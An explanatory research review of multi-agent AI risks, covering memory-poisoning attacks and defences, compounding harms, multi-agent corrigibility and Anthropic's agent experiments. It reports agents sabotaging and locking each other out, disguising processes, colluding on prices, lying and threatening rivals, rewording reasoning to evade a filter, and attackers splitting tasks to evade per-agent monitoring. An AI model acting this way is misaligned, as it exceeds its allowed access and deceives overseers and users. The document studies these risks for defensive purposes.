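Every run in *MemoryDojo* involved one agent, and Dash and colleagues left out memories that several users share. In a group, poison in one agent's memory can also affect agents that have no memory. *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS*, a set of demonstrations that the security firm Trail of Bits released in 2025, includes a system with one agent that browses the web and another that runs code. A malicious page leads the browsing agent to save a false user preference about how to handle code. When the user later sends that agent to a different page,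 the saved preference makes it pass the page's code to the second agent, which runs the code despite never having visited the malicious page.

This demonstration shows that such an attack is possible, but it doesn't measure how often the attack works. Trail of Bits recommends limiting memory to a fixed set of values when no person approves each entry. A weather assistant could store only "Fahrenheit" or "Celsius". That limit would have stopped the demonstrated attack, but it also rules out most of what people want an agent to remember.

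A shared store gives poison a more direct route, because all the other agents can read an entry from one agent's work. In *MAPLE-Guard*, Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested groups of eight agents with private and shared memories, and the attacker controlled three of the agents. When the task was to choose actions in simulated apps, groups running Qwen3.5-122B completed 42.5 per cent of tasks under attack, while similar groups completed 99 per cent without an attack. For Gemma 4 31B, the figures were 24 and 75 per cent. The attacked groups had different topologies from the others, but that is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

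The paper's own measure of damage is harder to interpret. It counts the honest agents' final answers that were wrong after the agent had retrieved poison, including some that would have been wrong anyway. It ranged from 21 to 84 per cent across five tests and two models. On questions about long chat histories, Gemma's damage score was 68 per cent, yet its groups completed more tasks under attack (38 per cent) than without one (34 per cent).

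Damage usually grew over successive rounds. In groups of 30 agents, it rose from 21.7 per cent in the first round to 26.5 per cent in the third, and in groups of 50 it rose from 20.5 to 24.3 per cent. The larger groups did no worse than the smaller ones with the same share of attackers.

Poison in a shared memory can spread between agents that have never exchanged a message. One agent saves a note, the system promotes it from private to shared memory, and another agent retrieves it in a later round. Defences that watch messages gave uneven results, and one raised the damage in the app test with Qwen from 35 to 57 per cent. Xiong and colleagues instead check entries when an agent writes them, when it retrieves them, when the system promotes them to shared memory and when another agent is about to read them. In tests that removed one check at a time, removing the check on promotion raised damage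 the most, from 0.9 to 14.5 per cent.

Their defence would probably work less well in an office than it did in these tests. It learned which memories had led to good results by using the benchmark's correct answers, which an ordinary firm would not have. In the app test with Gemma, damage was 0.1 per cent with this feedback and 16.3 per cent without it. The attackers also did not know about the defence, and part of the defence relies on fixed lists of suspicious phrases.

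### Contamination without an attacker

Shared memory can also mislead people when nobody intends harm. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, studied agents that serve several users from one memory. In their example, a hospital employee asks how many patients there were last year and explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. The definition is sensible, but the agent stores it without recording whose it is. When a colleague who means the calendar year asks the same question, the agent gives the wrong number.

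Using GPT-4o, the researchers found that such conventions changed the result of later tasks 57 to 71 per cent of the time across three task sets. These rates measure how readily an agent reuses a local rule in the wrong place. They don't show that the problem is prevalent, as the researchers claim, because the researchers wrote the 34 conventions by hand and paired each with related tasks that it was likely to spoil. Such clashes might be rare or common in a real office.

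The researchers also had a language model rewrite each record to remove personal conventions before the agent saved it. This cut the rate from 57 to 6 per cent in a Slack workspace, where the memory was conversation. In two hospital databases the rate fell less, from 71 to 33 per cent and from 60 to 41. The memory there included program code from earlier answers, and a rounding rule or date range often stayed in the code after the rewriting had removed it from the text. In the first database, 98 per cent of the failures before rewriting were confident wrong answers, so no error message would have warned users.

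### Whether the failure needs several agents

Memory poisoning can happen with only one agent, as it did in the *MemoryDojo* runs and the contaminated hospital answers. In the Trail of Bits demonstration, removing the agent that runs code would prevent the harm but leave the memory just as poisoned.

Shared memory lets poison reach agents that never saw its source. Private memories don't prevent this, because poison can also spread through documents, as it did in *Share-Borne AI Virus*. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that received harmful goals in their system prompts and saved them in memory for a later agent to pursue. When researchers disabled the memory tool, some agents passed the goals on through shared files. An operator who gives each agent its own memory therefore still has to check which files the agents share.

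### Cleaning up

If someone at the firm discovers the false bank details and deletes entry A, entry B still says that the agent paid the supplier at that account. The last column of the *MemoryDojo* results shows that at least one later copy was in the context in 18 to 40 per cent of poisoned retrievals, or 37 to 63 per cent with the adapted texts. In those cases, deleting only the original entries just beforehand would have left some poison behind. These are rough estimates of how often such a deletion would fail, because deleting an entry can change what else a search returns. Deleting the original early enough would also prevent many of the copies.

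Agents asked to clean their own memory often delete too much. In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested 310 cases on 24 combinations of agent program, memory system and model. They used a general clean-up request that did not identify the false entry. On average, the agents removed or neutralised the false content in 86 per cent of poisoned cases, but only 56 per cent of cases ended with the false content gone and all necessary harmless memories intact.

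The results depended heavily on the combination of memory system and agent program. With A-MEM, agents in OpenClaw cleaned up properly in 88 to 93 per cent of cases, but agents in Hermes did so in only 21 to 49 per cent. A firm therefore can't use tests from someone else's agent program to judge how recoverable a memory system will be in its own. Chen and colleagues also started each clean-up right after the poisoning, before later sessions could copy the false entry, so an agent that has worked from one for weeks would probably be harder to repair.

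A record of where entries came from helps find the bad ones. *memorywire* (2026), which proposes a common format for agent memories, compared seven recovery procedures. Deleting every entry from an untrusted source worked best, scoring 0.64 for recovery. Tools that scanned for signs of injection scored 0.036, close to doing nothing, because the poisoned entries were plausible false facts. No automatic procedure could deal with a malicious instruction inside an otherwise genuine entry from a trusted source, since deleting the entry also destroys the genuine part. The proposed tool sets such entries aside for a person to review.

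For the firm's bills, the record would have to show each entry's sources as well as its author. The agent itself wrote B, so a search for entries by outsiders would miss it unless the record also showed that B drew on A. The defence by Xiong and colleagues keeps this kind of history and treats anything derived from a suspect entry as suspect too, though to a lesser degree.

Even deleting every poisoned entry may not correct work already under way. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a case in which three false memories supported the same wrong answer. Several repair methods deleted all three, but the agent still gave that answer because earlier steps of its work relied on them. It recovered only when the repair method also reran those steps. The researchers chose this single case as an illustration, but the same thing could easily happen at the firm. If the agent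 has already used the false account number to prepare next week's payments, those payments will go to the wrong account even after someone has deleted both A and B.

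## Harm from a sequence of steps that each look acceptable

In the office example, every message, task and payment was genuine, and only the total of the three refunds was wrong. Comparing each payment with its own limit more carefully would not have helped. There was also no false entry to find and delete, as there is in a poisoned memory.

### Eight purchases

Suppose a firm has eight purchasing agents that share a budget of 50,000, and each has a personal limit of 10,000. Each agent approves one purchase for 9,000. An auditor who looks at any one approval finds nothing wrong, but together the agents have spent 72,000, which is 22,000 over the budget.

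The sixth purchase raised the total from 45,000 to 54,000, which put it over budget. But the sixth agent did exactly what the first one did, and it was sixth only by chance.

The firm could lower the limit. If each agent buys only once, a limit of 6,250 keeps total spending within the budget, but then no agent can make a 9,000 purchase even when nothing has been spent. Or the firm could keep a running total that agents check before buying. This works only if each agent checks the total and reserves the money in a single operation. Suppose four agents have spent 36,000 and two more check the total at the same moment. Both see that 14,000 is left and spend 9,000 each, and the total is again 54,000.

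### Totals, combinations and order

No set of personal limits avoids this trade-off. The firm would accept either agent 1 or agent 2 spending the whole 50,000 if the others spent nothing. If each agent's check depends only on its own purchase, checks that allow both of these cases must also allow the two agents to spend 50,000 each.

More generally, let *A*ᵢ be the set of actions that agent *i*'s check allows. The combinations that pass every check form the product *A*₁ × *A*₂ × … × *A*ₙ, which contains every way of picking one allowed action for each agent. Separate checks can match a rule exactly only if the combinations the rule permits also form such a product. A rule that every agent must write in English meets this condition, but a shared budget doesn't. For any rule that doesn't meet it, separate checks will let some violations through, block some harmless combinations, or both.

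Rules about combinations and order have the same problem. In the payroll example, reading the salary file and sending outside mail were each harmless without the other. Order matters when, for example, one agent backs up a database and another deletes old records. Both actions are allowed, but the firm loses data if the deletion comes first, and the deleting agent can't tell from its own task whether the backup has finished. Some person or program has to look at all the relevant actions together. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) likewise argue in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* that effects need to be assessed across the whole system.

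Attackers can exploit this gap, as the hacking group GTG-1002 did when it split its espionage campaign among sub-agents. Anthropic disclosed the campaign in November 2025. Anderson cites research by Makins and colleagues in which monitoring each agent separately failed against broadly similar attacks.

### Fifteen simulated risks

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated 15 risks in four classes. Five come from incentives: agents keep prices high without an agreement, monopolise a scarce resource, avoid unrewarding tasks, misreport what they know, or exploit what others don't know. Two concern group judgement, where agents follow a majority or an authority against the evidence. Five concern rigid organisation: agents fail to settle conflicts without an arbitrator, stick to outdated instructions, don't ask about ambiguous requests,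 duplicate work, or abandon their roles. In the last three, agents overload a shared resource, hide messages in ordinary text (which they failed to do in all ten runs), or distort information as they pass it on.

The project's web page, *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and Wang, 2025), lists the models as GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the rates may not hold for current models.

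One simulation closely resembles the purchasing example. Five agents shared a server with 20 units of computing power per round, and each could request between 2 and 8. If requests totaled more than 20, the server cut every share steeply. For example, each agent got 4 units if all five asked for 4, but only 2 if all five asked for 8. The researchers tried three prompts, with three runs of five rounds for each. In the first, they told the agents to put their own work first; in the second, to put staying within the capacity first; and in the third, to pursue both goals, without ranking them. The second and third prompts reduced the overload, but none eliminated it. Some agents still wouldn't ask for less, even though they received a report on the allocations every round. A personal cap of 4 would have prevented any overload, but it would also have left power unused whenever one agent needed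 more than 4 and another needed less.

### What gets lost in a handoff

To test sequential handoffs, Huang and colleagues had three agents turn a technical report on a product into an advert. An engineer agent interpreted the report, a designer agent wrote the advert from that interpretation, and a product manager agent polished the draft. Each agent saw only the text from the one before it. GPT-5 then compared the advert with the report and scored the distortion from 1 (accurate) to 10 (invented claims).

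The researchers did three runs for each of five products, and the average scores ranged from 5.7 to 7.3. A score of 4 to 6 means that the advert left out an important condition, for example by calling a device "beach-ready" when it is waterproof only in pools. A score of 7 or 8 means a severe inaccuracy. The researchers counted 61 distortions: 32 omissions, 24 exaggerations, 3 misrepresentations and 2 fabrications.

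These adverts were clearly misleading, but the experiment doesn't show that the handoffs made them so. Adverts often exaggerate and leave out conditions even when the writer has the full report. The researchers did not have a single agent write an advert straight from the report for comparison, and they scored only the final text, so the scores don't show where the meaning changed. They tested no remedies, but they recommend a human proofreader. Showing every agent all the earlier documents could also help, but they consider this a poor solution because it would use many more tokens.

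Another test of pipelines did compare them with a single model. GPT-4o received ambiguous requests, such as a trip to Springfield, a name many American towns share. On its own, the model always asked what the user meant. In the pipelines, a planner passed travel requests to booking agents, or a parser passed trading requests to agents that placed the orders. Across four requests with three runs each, neither the planner nor the parser ever asked. The planner picked a Springfield, and the parser turned a trade of unspecified type into an order to buy. The later agents didn't ask either, even when they had enough information to notice the problem.

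### Deferring to the senior colleague

The test of deference to authority used a chain of five medical agents. The first added risk scores to a patient's record, and the second applied clinical guidelines and recommended the correct treatment, plan A. The third played a senior clinician whose prompt made it discount written data and recommend plan B, which was wrong. The fourth checked for allergies, dosing errors and absolute contraindications (conditions that rule a treatment out), and the fifth issued the final plan.

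The researchers ran two versions of the chain ten times each. The final plan was A every time when the prompts for the last two agents didn't mention the clinician's standing, and B every time when they described the clinician as highly experienced. The second version's prompts also warned that authorities can be wrong, which evidently didn't help. The researchers tried no other safeguard.

A jump from none out of ten to ten out of ten is much too large to be chance. But every run used the same clinical inputs, so the ten runs show how reliably one case goes wrong, and a different case might turn out differently. The checking agent's failure is also less surprising than it sounds, because its instructions limited it to procedural checks and told it not to add its own clinical reasoning.

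### Duplicated work and abandoned roles

Huang and colleagues tested two kinds of role failure. In the first test, one agent divided a market research report for a new coffee shop among three workers. In nine of the 18 runs, the workers saw only their assignments, and in the other nine they also saw the user's original request. GPT-5 scored the duplication from 1 to 10.

The workers' output overlapped in every run, and more so when they could see the original request. Overlap was especially high when the job suited two workers but the allocating agent gave the third work anyway. The three such runs with the request visible scored 6, 7 and 8 for overlap. The researchers suggest merging duplicated passages afterwards and leaving unneeded agents idle, but tested neither. Hiding the request seems to reduce duplication, but the researchers suspect that agents in the advert pipeline distorted the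 message because they couldn't see the original report. A developer who hides the request to reduce duplication may therefore make distortion more likely.

In the second test, a picking agent took items off warehouse shelves and a faster packing agent shipped them. An agent earned 10 points for each operation it completed and lost 0.1 for each second it was idle. The packer was often idle, and nothing prevented it from picking. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the packer took over picking in nine of ten runs, in four of them from the start. With GPT-4o mini, it never did, even when waiting lowered its score to −18.8.

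The researchers count any such switch as a failure. Their formal definition also requires the switch to make the group perform worse, but they did not measure whether it did. A packer that helps with picking when it has nothing to pack may be doing what the warehouse needs. Switching would be a problem if the roles existed for safety, for instance if the firm wanted one agent to order goods and another to confirm their arrival.

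### Interaction or instructions?

The project page makes the strong claim that these risks arise only when several agents work together, and that nobody can predict or prevent them by examining one agent. It also says that none of the agents in its examples, including the medical chain, was individually broken.

That is hard to accept for the medical chain, where the researchers had written a prompt to make the senior clinician wrong. The description of the clinician in the last two agents' prompts changed the outcome. A single model given the same two recommendations and the same description might well choose plan B too. The researchers didn't test this, so they can't rule out that the prompt alone explains the result.

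The Springfield example has a similar weakness. The planner acted first, so it had received nothing from the other agents when it failed to ask its question. Its assigned role is a more likely cause than interaction, and giving that role to a lone model would test this. The warehouse agents exchanged no messages, and the scoring rewarded the packer for leaving its post. A trading pipeline rarely changed course when the market news turned bad, but some of its runs had started with an instruction never to sell.

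The evidence that interaction between agents causes the harm is stronger when their actions add up to too much or overlap. One agent that asks for 8 of the server's 20 units harms nobody, and a worker on its own can't duplicate a colleague's work. These failures need several agents by definition, though the prompts still affect how often they occur.

The prompts can still be realistic. Firms do give agents job titles and targets, and a firm that labels one agent as the expert should expect others to defer to it. The distinction matters for testing because a developer can test an agent alone to find out whether its role prompt stops it from asking questions, but no test of a single purchasing agent will reveal a budget overrun.

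Huang and colleagues conclude that instructions are often not enough and recommend building constraints into the system itself. Their results mostly fit this, but in one experiment changing a prompt seemed to be enough. Three agents with conflicting cultural norms had to plan a festival together, while a fourth summarised their positions. Without mediation, only one of three runs reached the agreement threshold, and it didn't stay there consistently. When the researchers changed the fourth agent's prompt so that it proposed compromises, all three runs passed the threshold and stayed above it. However, the fourth agent also scored how close the others were to agreeing, so it was partly judging the success of its own mediation.

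### Corrigible alone, incorrigible together

A mathematical model can separate the effect of interaction from the effect of prompts because it fixes each agent's preferences in advance. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) uses such a model to study corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people oversee, correct or switch it off. It shows that a group of corrigible agents may not itself be corrigible.

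They build on *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which one agent can act, switch itself off, or wait for a human to approve or stop the action. The agent is corrigible if it values waiting at least as much as either alternative. Suppose it thinks an action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6. Acting is then worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the human always judges correctly, waiting is worth 5, because the human approves the action if it's worth 10 and stops it if it's worth −6. The agent waits because the human can tell which value is correct and it can't.

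A less reliable human makes waiting less attractive. In the model, the human approves an action worth *u* with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−*u*/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. If the agent's belief about *u* follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Agrawal and colleagues prove that it is corrigible exactly when

|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β).

For example, with σ = 4 and β = 2, the agent waits if it expects the action to be worth between −4 and 4. It acts without asking if the expected value is above that range, and switches itself off if the value is below it. Greater uncertainty widens the range, and a less reliable human narrows it.

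Adding a second agent can change the first agent's choice even if the first agent stays the same. In an example from an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues imagine two countries whose AI systems both detect a threat to the undersea cable network. Acting at once secures a country's own systems, while waiting allows a coordinated response. The table gives one system's payoff, and the other's is symmetrical.

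| This system's choice | Other acts | Other waits | Other is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Wait | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The argument then runs as follows.

1. With the other system off, waiting gives 5 and acting gives 4. Each system therefore prefers to wait, so each is individually corrigible.
2. If the other system waits, waiting gives 6 and acting gives 4. Both waiting is therefore a Nash equilibrium, which means that neither system gains by changing only its own choice.
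3. If the other system acts, acting gives 3 and waiting gives only 2. Both acting is therefore a Nash equilibrium too.
4. A group counts as corrigible only if everyone waiting is an equilibrium and no equilibrium contains an agent that would rather not wait. The equilibrium in which both act breaks this condition, so the group is not corrigible.

Both systems would be better off if both waited, with 6 each instead of 3. Each system would pass a safety test with the other switched off, so testing them separately would miss the danger.

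The example shows that the bad outcome is possible, not that it is likely. Suppose each system believes the other will act with probability *p* and otherwise wait. With these payoffs, acting is worth 4 − *p* on average and waiting is worth 6 − 4*p*, so acting is better only when *p* is above two-thirds. If each system had reliable information that the other was waiting, both would remain corrigible.

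Agrawal and colleagues also find that a group is corrigible exactly when each agent is, if everyone receives the same payoff and the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values. They call this result "knife-edge" because group incorrigibility appears in several cases where the values don't add up this way. Agents in an office will often face such cases. For example, refunding a customer for a late delivery may be worth doing once, but a second refund for the same delivery only loses money.

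### Organisations that behave worse than their members

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how real language models behave in groups, which the theory does not show. In the comparisons described in the first section, Shen, Zhu and colleagues used the same model for the single agent and the group. They also gave the single consultant a list of the group's roles and asked it to simulate their discussion, so the group's worse behaviour is unlikely to come just from playing the role of a consultancy.

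The ten consultancy tasks drew on cases where US federal agencies had penalised companies. In one, a bank wanted more profit from its loans and pointed out that poorer customers and some minorities paid the most in fees. A single agent running Claude Opus 4.1 refused to target them and proposed fairer products. The group, however, produced a plan to find profitable customers in low-income postcodes, along with paperwork to defend the practice to regulators.

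Across these tasks, single agents scored 2.92 points higher for ethics on a scale from 1 to 7, and 2.27 points higher with refusals excluded. Language models assigned these scores using criteria from the published principles that Anthropic trains Claude to follow. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing where they came from also preferred the single agents' work, by 0.72 to 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only one person rated each proposal, and the raters were not ethicists, but their agreement with the language models makes it unlikely that the automatic scoring alone produced the gap.

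The transcripts suggest two causes. When the groups divided the work, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but those with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, mostly did not. Concerns that did come up often had no effect. Agents busy with their own tasks ignored emails from those who objected, and then stopped writing to them. In the software teams, reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work without comparing it with their own.

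Dividing work among agents can cause harm that no agent chose. In a news recommendation task, the system had to attract readers while limiting misinformation. In one run, an agent wrote documentation that gave reducing misinformation as a goal, while another wrote code that ranked the articles with the highest misinformation scores first. Misinformation made up 88 per cent of the top 50 recommendations, compared with 20 per cent for a single agent. A reviewer who checked either file alone might have missed the problem, because sorting by that score would make sense in a tool for fact-checkers.

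The gap depends heavily on the model. The table shows how far the groups' average ethics score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell below that of single agents.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendations | 0.142 | 0.142 |

With Opus 4.5, the gap between single agents and groups nearly disappeared on two kinds of task, though a few of the groups' consultancy proposals still scored very low. On news recommendations, single agents and groups became more careful by the same amount, so the gap did not change. Claude Sonnet 4 showed large gaps like those of Opus 4.1. GPT-4.1 showed no general gap, because its single agents also scored poorly. GPT-5 mini showed no general gap either. Its groups were worse at the business task because the agents often failed to send their emails correctly.

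Shen and colleagues also tried 90 ways of organising the consultancy, with 3 to 16 agents and different roles and lines of communication. The arrangement made little difference, but adding even a few agents told to ignore ethics made the proposals less ethical without a matching gain in business value.

These results are good evidence that testing a model alone can miss bad behaviour in a group. But a firm could catch both failures by checking the finished work. Anyone who read the bank proposal could see what was wrong with it, and counting the false articles in the final recommendations would have exposed the ranking error. In the purchasing example there is no finished work to check, only eight separate approvals, so the firm has to add them up before the money is spent.

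## Identical agents that collide in a shared environment

A firm that wants thirty agents can run thirty copies of the same model. The copies share the model's habits as well as its skills, so a choice that would be harmless in one agent can cause trouble when all thirty make it at once. Much of the evidence for this comes from *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, a set of experiments that Anthropic's Frontier Red Team published on 13 August 2026. The experiments also cover what copies do when their tasks conflict and how well they judge what other agents tell them.

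### The same choice at the same time

In one experiment, 30 agents running the same model came online together to build a computer game. Eighteen of them decided to start a branch (a separate line of work on the project's code) named "mvp-game-loop". Two agents picked at random therefore had at least a 35 per cent chance of clashing.

In a writers' workshop, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", though nobody had suggested a subject. When a group of agents each had to create something impressive, over half built a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating rays of light, or a compiler that can compile itself. These agents could talk to one another, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

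Anthropic explains that agents can differ only in their model, harness and context. When all three are similar, agents tend to act alike even with a huge range of options.

Similarity among agents doesn't change the average number of mistakes, but it makes them happen together. Suppose each of 30 agents has a 10 per cent chance of making a certain mistake. On average three make it, whether or not the agents are alike. If they err independently, the chance that at least half make it on the same occasion is about 1 in 28 million. If they always choose alike, all 30 make it 10 per cent of the time.

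Using identical agents also makes checking less effective. If three independent reviewers each miss a tenth of all errors, an error gets past all three about one time in a thousand, but three copies that miss the same errors still miss a tenth. Anderson therefore recommends monitoring a group of agents with a different model from theirs, ideally one from a different model family.

Acting alike does more damage when agents compete for something scarce. In another experiment, agents had to submit jobs through a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They soon set up background programs that each requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted only 117 jobs.

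The queue is weaker evidence about similarity than the branch names are, because any agent gains by asking faster than the others, so a group of different models might have flooded the queue too. A commentary on the experiments, *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), proposes building request limits into the system, which should help whatever the cause. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on rules, but notes that its success would depend on the agents' prompts and motives. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the others but everyone loses if all do it, the agents all betrayed one another at the same moment even though they could communicate.

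The most serious limit of these experiments is that every agent ran on a Claude model. Without a mixed group for comparison, the researchers can't tell how much of the agreement came from sharing a model and how much from sharing a prompt. They expect agents in real use to vary more, because those agents will have different histories and won't all be Claude, but still to behave much more alike than people would in the same situation.

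### Working on the same code

Copies can also start to behave differently as they work. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. With Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws, while independent agents each assigned a place to search found 21.

That comparison is skewed in the group's favor, because the group used 27 million tokens and the independent agents used 6.5 million. The group could also search anywhere, and about half of the flaws it found were outside the directories where the independent agents had to look. Within those directories, the two methods found a similar number of flaws per token. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so a firm could reasonably use both methods.

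Building a game is harder to divide among agents than searching for flaws, where one agent's oversight doesn't spoil another's work. Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to make a text-based fantasy game. Agents proposed changes through pull requests, which add code to the main version once merged. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but they merged very few. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.

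Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their pull requests, but mainly because the typical agent kept to files it had written almost entirely by itself. Of the five models, only Sonnet 5 both shared files and merged most of its work, though all the games were bad, including its own.

Giving the agents fixed roles, or naming one of them chief executive, made little difference. *The Agents Called a Truce* argues that the chief executive failed because it was only a role in a prompt, with no power to cancel work or control a budget. This explanation is plausible, but Anthropic did not test a chief executive with those powers.

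### Three copies and one backend

Agents can't keep to separate files when they all have to change the same thing. Anthropic told three copies of a model to migrate the same Python backend, the part of an application that runs on a server, but told one to use Rust, another Go and the third TypeScript. Each agent worked from its own virtual machine, the backend ran on a fourth, and no agent knew at first that the others existed. The researchers ran 120 episodes with each model and watched each one for four hours.

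The backend could end up in only one of the three languages. If the Rust agent installed its version, the Go agent would find its own work gone, with no information in its context that someone else had asked for Rust. With every model, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. Each protected its own version and undid the others', which they took as further obstruction. This grew into sabotage. Agents locked one another out of accounts, repeatedly stopped one another's programs and disguised their own.

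The agents were right that the others were undoing their work, but they mistook conflicting orders for hostility. When agents recognised this, they could often stop fighting.

Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four kinds:

- *Force*: an agent settled the matter by locking the others out.
- *Passivity*: all but one of the agents refused to take part any longer.
- *Truce*: all three agreed to a resolution, by standing down or in some other way.
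- *Unsettled*: the conflict was still going on when the episode ended.

Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or stayed unsettled. Most runs with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 settled within two hours. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 per cent of its runs, or about 118 out of 120.

That figure understates Mythos 5's use of force, because in some runs with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, an agent first won by force, then reversed what it had done and agreed to a truce. Anthropic concludes that models better at carrying out tasks are not necessarily better at coordinating, and can turn to force sooner. For an operator, the share of runs with a lockout at any point would matter as much as the final outcome, because a lockout can do damage before it is reversed.

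The truces also varied in quality. In many successful ones, the agents apologised in notes or in the project's history, removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked a person to step in. This was probably the best they could do, because only the people giving the orders could decide which language they wanted.

In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents instead held a contest to see which language gave the fastest application. In one run, the Rust agent proposed the contest because it expected Rust to win, and in its reasoning it reminded itself not to appear to be choosing a measure that suited it. The Go and TypeScript agents accepted the result and gave up the tasks their users had set. As *The Agents Called a Truce* points out, a contest like this counts as a truce but fails two of the three users.

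### Where the fault lies

Nobody had compromised these agents. Each was following a genuine order, so a filter for injected instructions would have found nothing, and a signature would have confirmed that the order was real. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 reports the best result yet on an outside test of resistance to prompt injection, but that resistance doesn't help when legitimate orders conflict.

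Without the other two agents, the third would presumably have finished its migration, so the conflict needed several agents. But unlike the refund example, where every step was acceptable, this case involved locking another agent out of a server, which is not acceptable and which someone watching a single agent could have spotted.

The people who gave the orders created a conflict that no agent could resolve by working harder, and whoever set up the machines gave the agents enough access to lock one another out. The agents then escalated when they could have stopped and asked. Their behavior matters too, because different models responded very differently to the same kind of conflict.

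Failing to recognise sabotage as harmful doesn't seem to fully explain the agents' behaviour. In its reasoning, one Mythos Preview agent called a lockout very aggressive and potentially harmful to real colleagues, but still considered it as a way to end the fight. Similarly, the system card reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal, and Anthropic's analysis of the model's internals indicates that it is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive.

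The researchers deliberately set up both the conflicting orders and the access. *The Agents Called a Truce* argues that the two rarely occur together in ordinary use, which would make the experiment a stress test, so its rates don't measure how often agents fight in real systems. The commentary also notes that Anthropic published the work as a blog post, without a formal paper or code, so outsiders would find it hard to check.

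Anthropic writes that behaviour in real use inspired the experiment, but does not identify the case. Its system card describes one accident that looks similar. Mythos 5 agents were working on maths problems, and a fault sometimes started several of them in the same folder, sharing files and a limit on requests. Many stopped the other agents' processes and tried to protect their own. They also wrongly concluded that a filter was stopping them because of words in their reasoning, so they changed their wording.

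These agents shared resources but had no conflicting orders, and nobody had arranged the clash. Anthropic had seen this only once, so the accident shows that such clashes can occur outside a planned experiment but not that they are common.

### Agents that agree on a price

Agents can also cooperate when they should compete. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell goods bought at identical wholesale prices, and told each to maximise its own profit. Economists call this a Bertrand game. Customers buy from the cheapest seller, so in a single round a seller can gain by slightly undercutting any rival who charges more than cost. Competition should therefore push prices down towards cost.

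The agents colluded when they had a private channel. In the first round, one told the others that a price war would hurt everyone's margins, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When the researchers removed all direct channels, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by using a public board of listings.

Sellers can keep prices high without talking if they expect to meet again. Suppose *n* sellers share a total profit of π in each round. A seller that undercuts the rest can take almost all of π once, but then earns nothing if the others respond by cutting their prices to cost for good. A seller that keeps to the high price earns π/*n* every round. If it values each round's profit at a fraction δ of the previous round's, those earnings are worth

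(π/*n*) / (1 − δ).

This is at least π, the most a seller could gain by undercutting, when δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*. The threshold is two-thirds for three sellers and seven-eighths for eight. Sellers in a larger group therefore need more patience to keep prices high, but they can still do it if they are patient enough.

Sellers that compete fiercely also end up charging equal prices, but close to cost, so equal prices alone don't prove collusion. Anthropic does not report how far the matched prices were above the wholesale price. The explicit agreements on minimum prices are clearer evidence of collusion. In simulations by Huang and colleagues, some sellers also kept prices high without an agreement. The agents in these simulations ran on models from OpenAI and Google, so the risk is probably not limited to Claude.

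Training can encourage this behaviour. Anderson describes how Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated business competition between agents. Anthropic attributed this partly to training on business tasks and partly to training meant to help the model resist hostile agents. When it left that training out for Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. Training an agent to resist hostile agents may therefore also make it more willing to exploit others.

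### Whom to believe

Anthropic ran two more tests of how agents handle information from one another. In the first, a listening agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, and could learn about the world only from four scouts. The scouts were scripts, and one lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered. Nobody warned the listener that a scout might be unreliable. The scouts' reports partly overlapped, so if one called a road fast and two others called it slow, the listener had reason to doubt the first.

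The researchers compared each model with two simple strategies. One was to trust every report, and the other was to ignore the lying scout as soon as two other scouts contradicted it. Newer models came closer to the second strategy. On the routing task, as the scout lied more often, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent.

The second test used a design from social psychology called a hidden profile. Four agents discussed two options, for example in hiring or buying property, and then voted for one. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but individual agents also held private facts that should have tipped the decision to the right one. To succeed, the group needed an agent to realise that its private fact was important and mention it, and the others to believe it.

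Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85 per cent of 400 episodes. Groups of the other models did so in 17 to 36 per cent, worse than a coin toss. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, so the groups' problem was failing to combine their information or to act on it. Discussion may still have helped a little, because agents that voted on the shared facts alone would have been wrong nearly every time.

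In both tests, a listener may hear one agent disagree with several others. In the first, the dissenter is a lying scout that the listener should ignore, but in the second, it has a private fact and is right, so the others should change their minds. Telling agents to trust dissenters less will therefore help them resist the liar but make them miss more private facts, and telling them to trust dissenters more will have the opposite effect.

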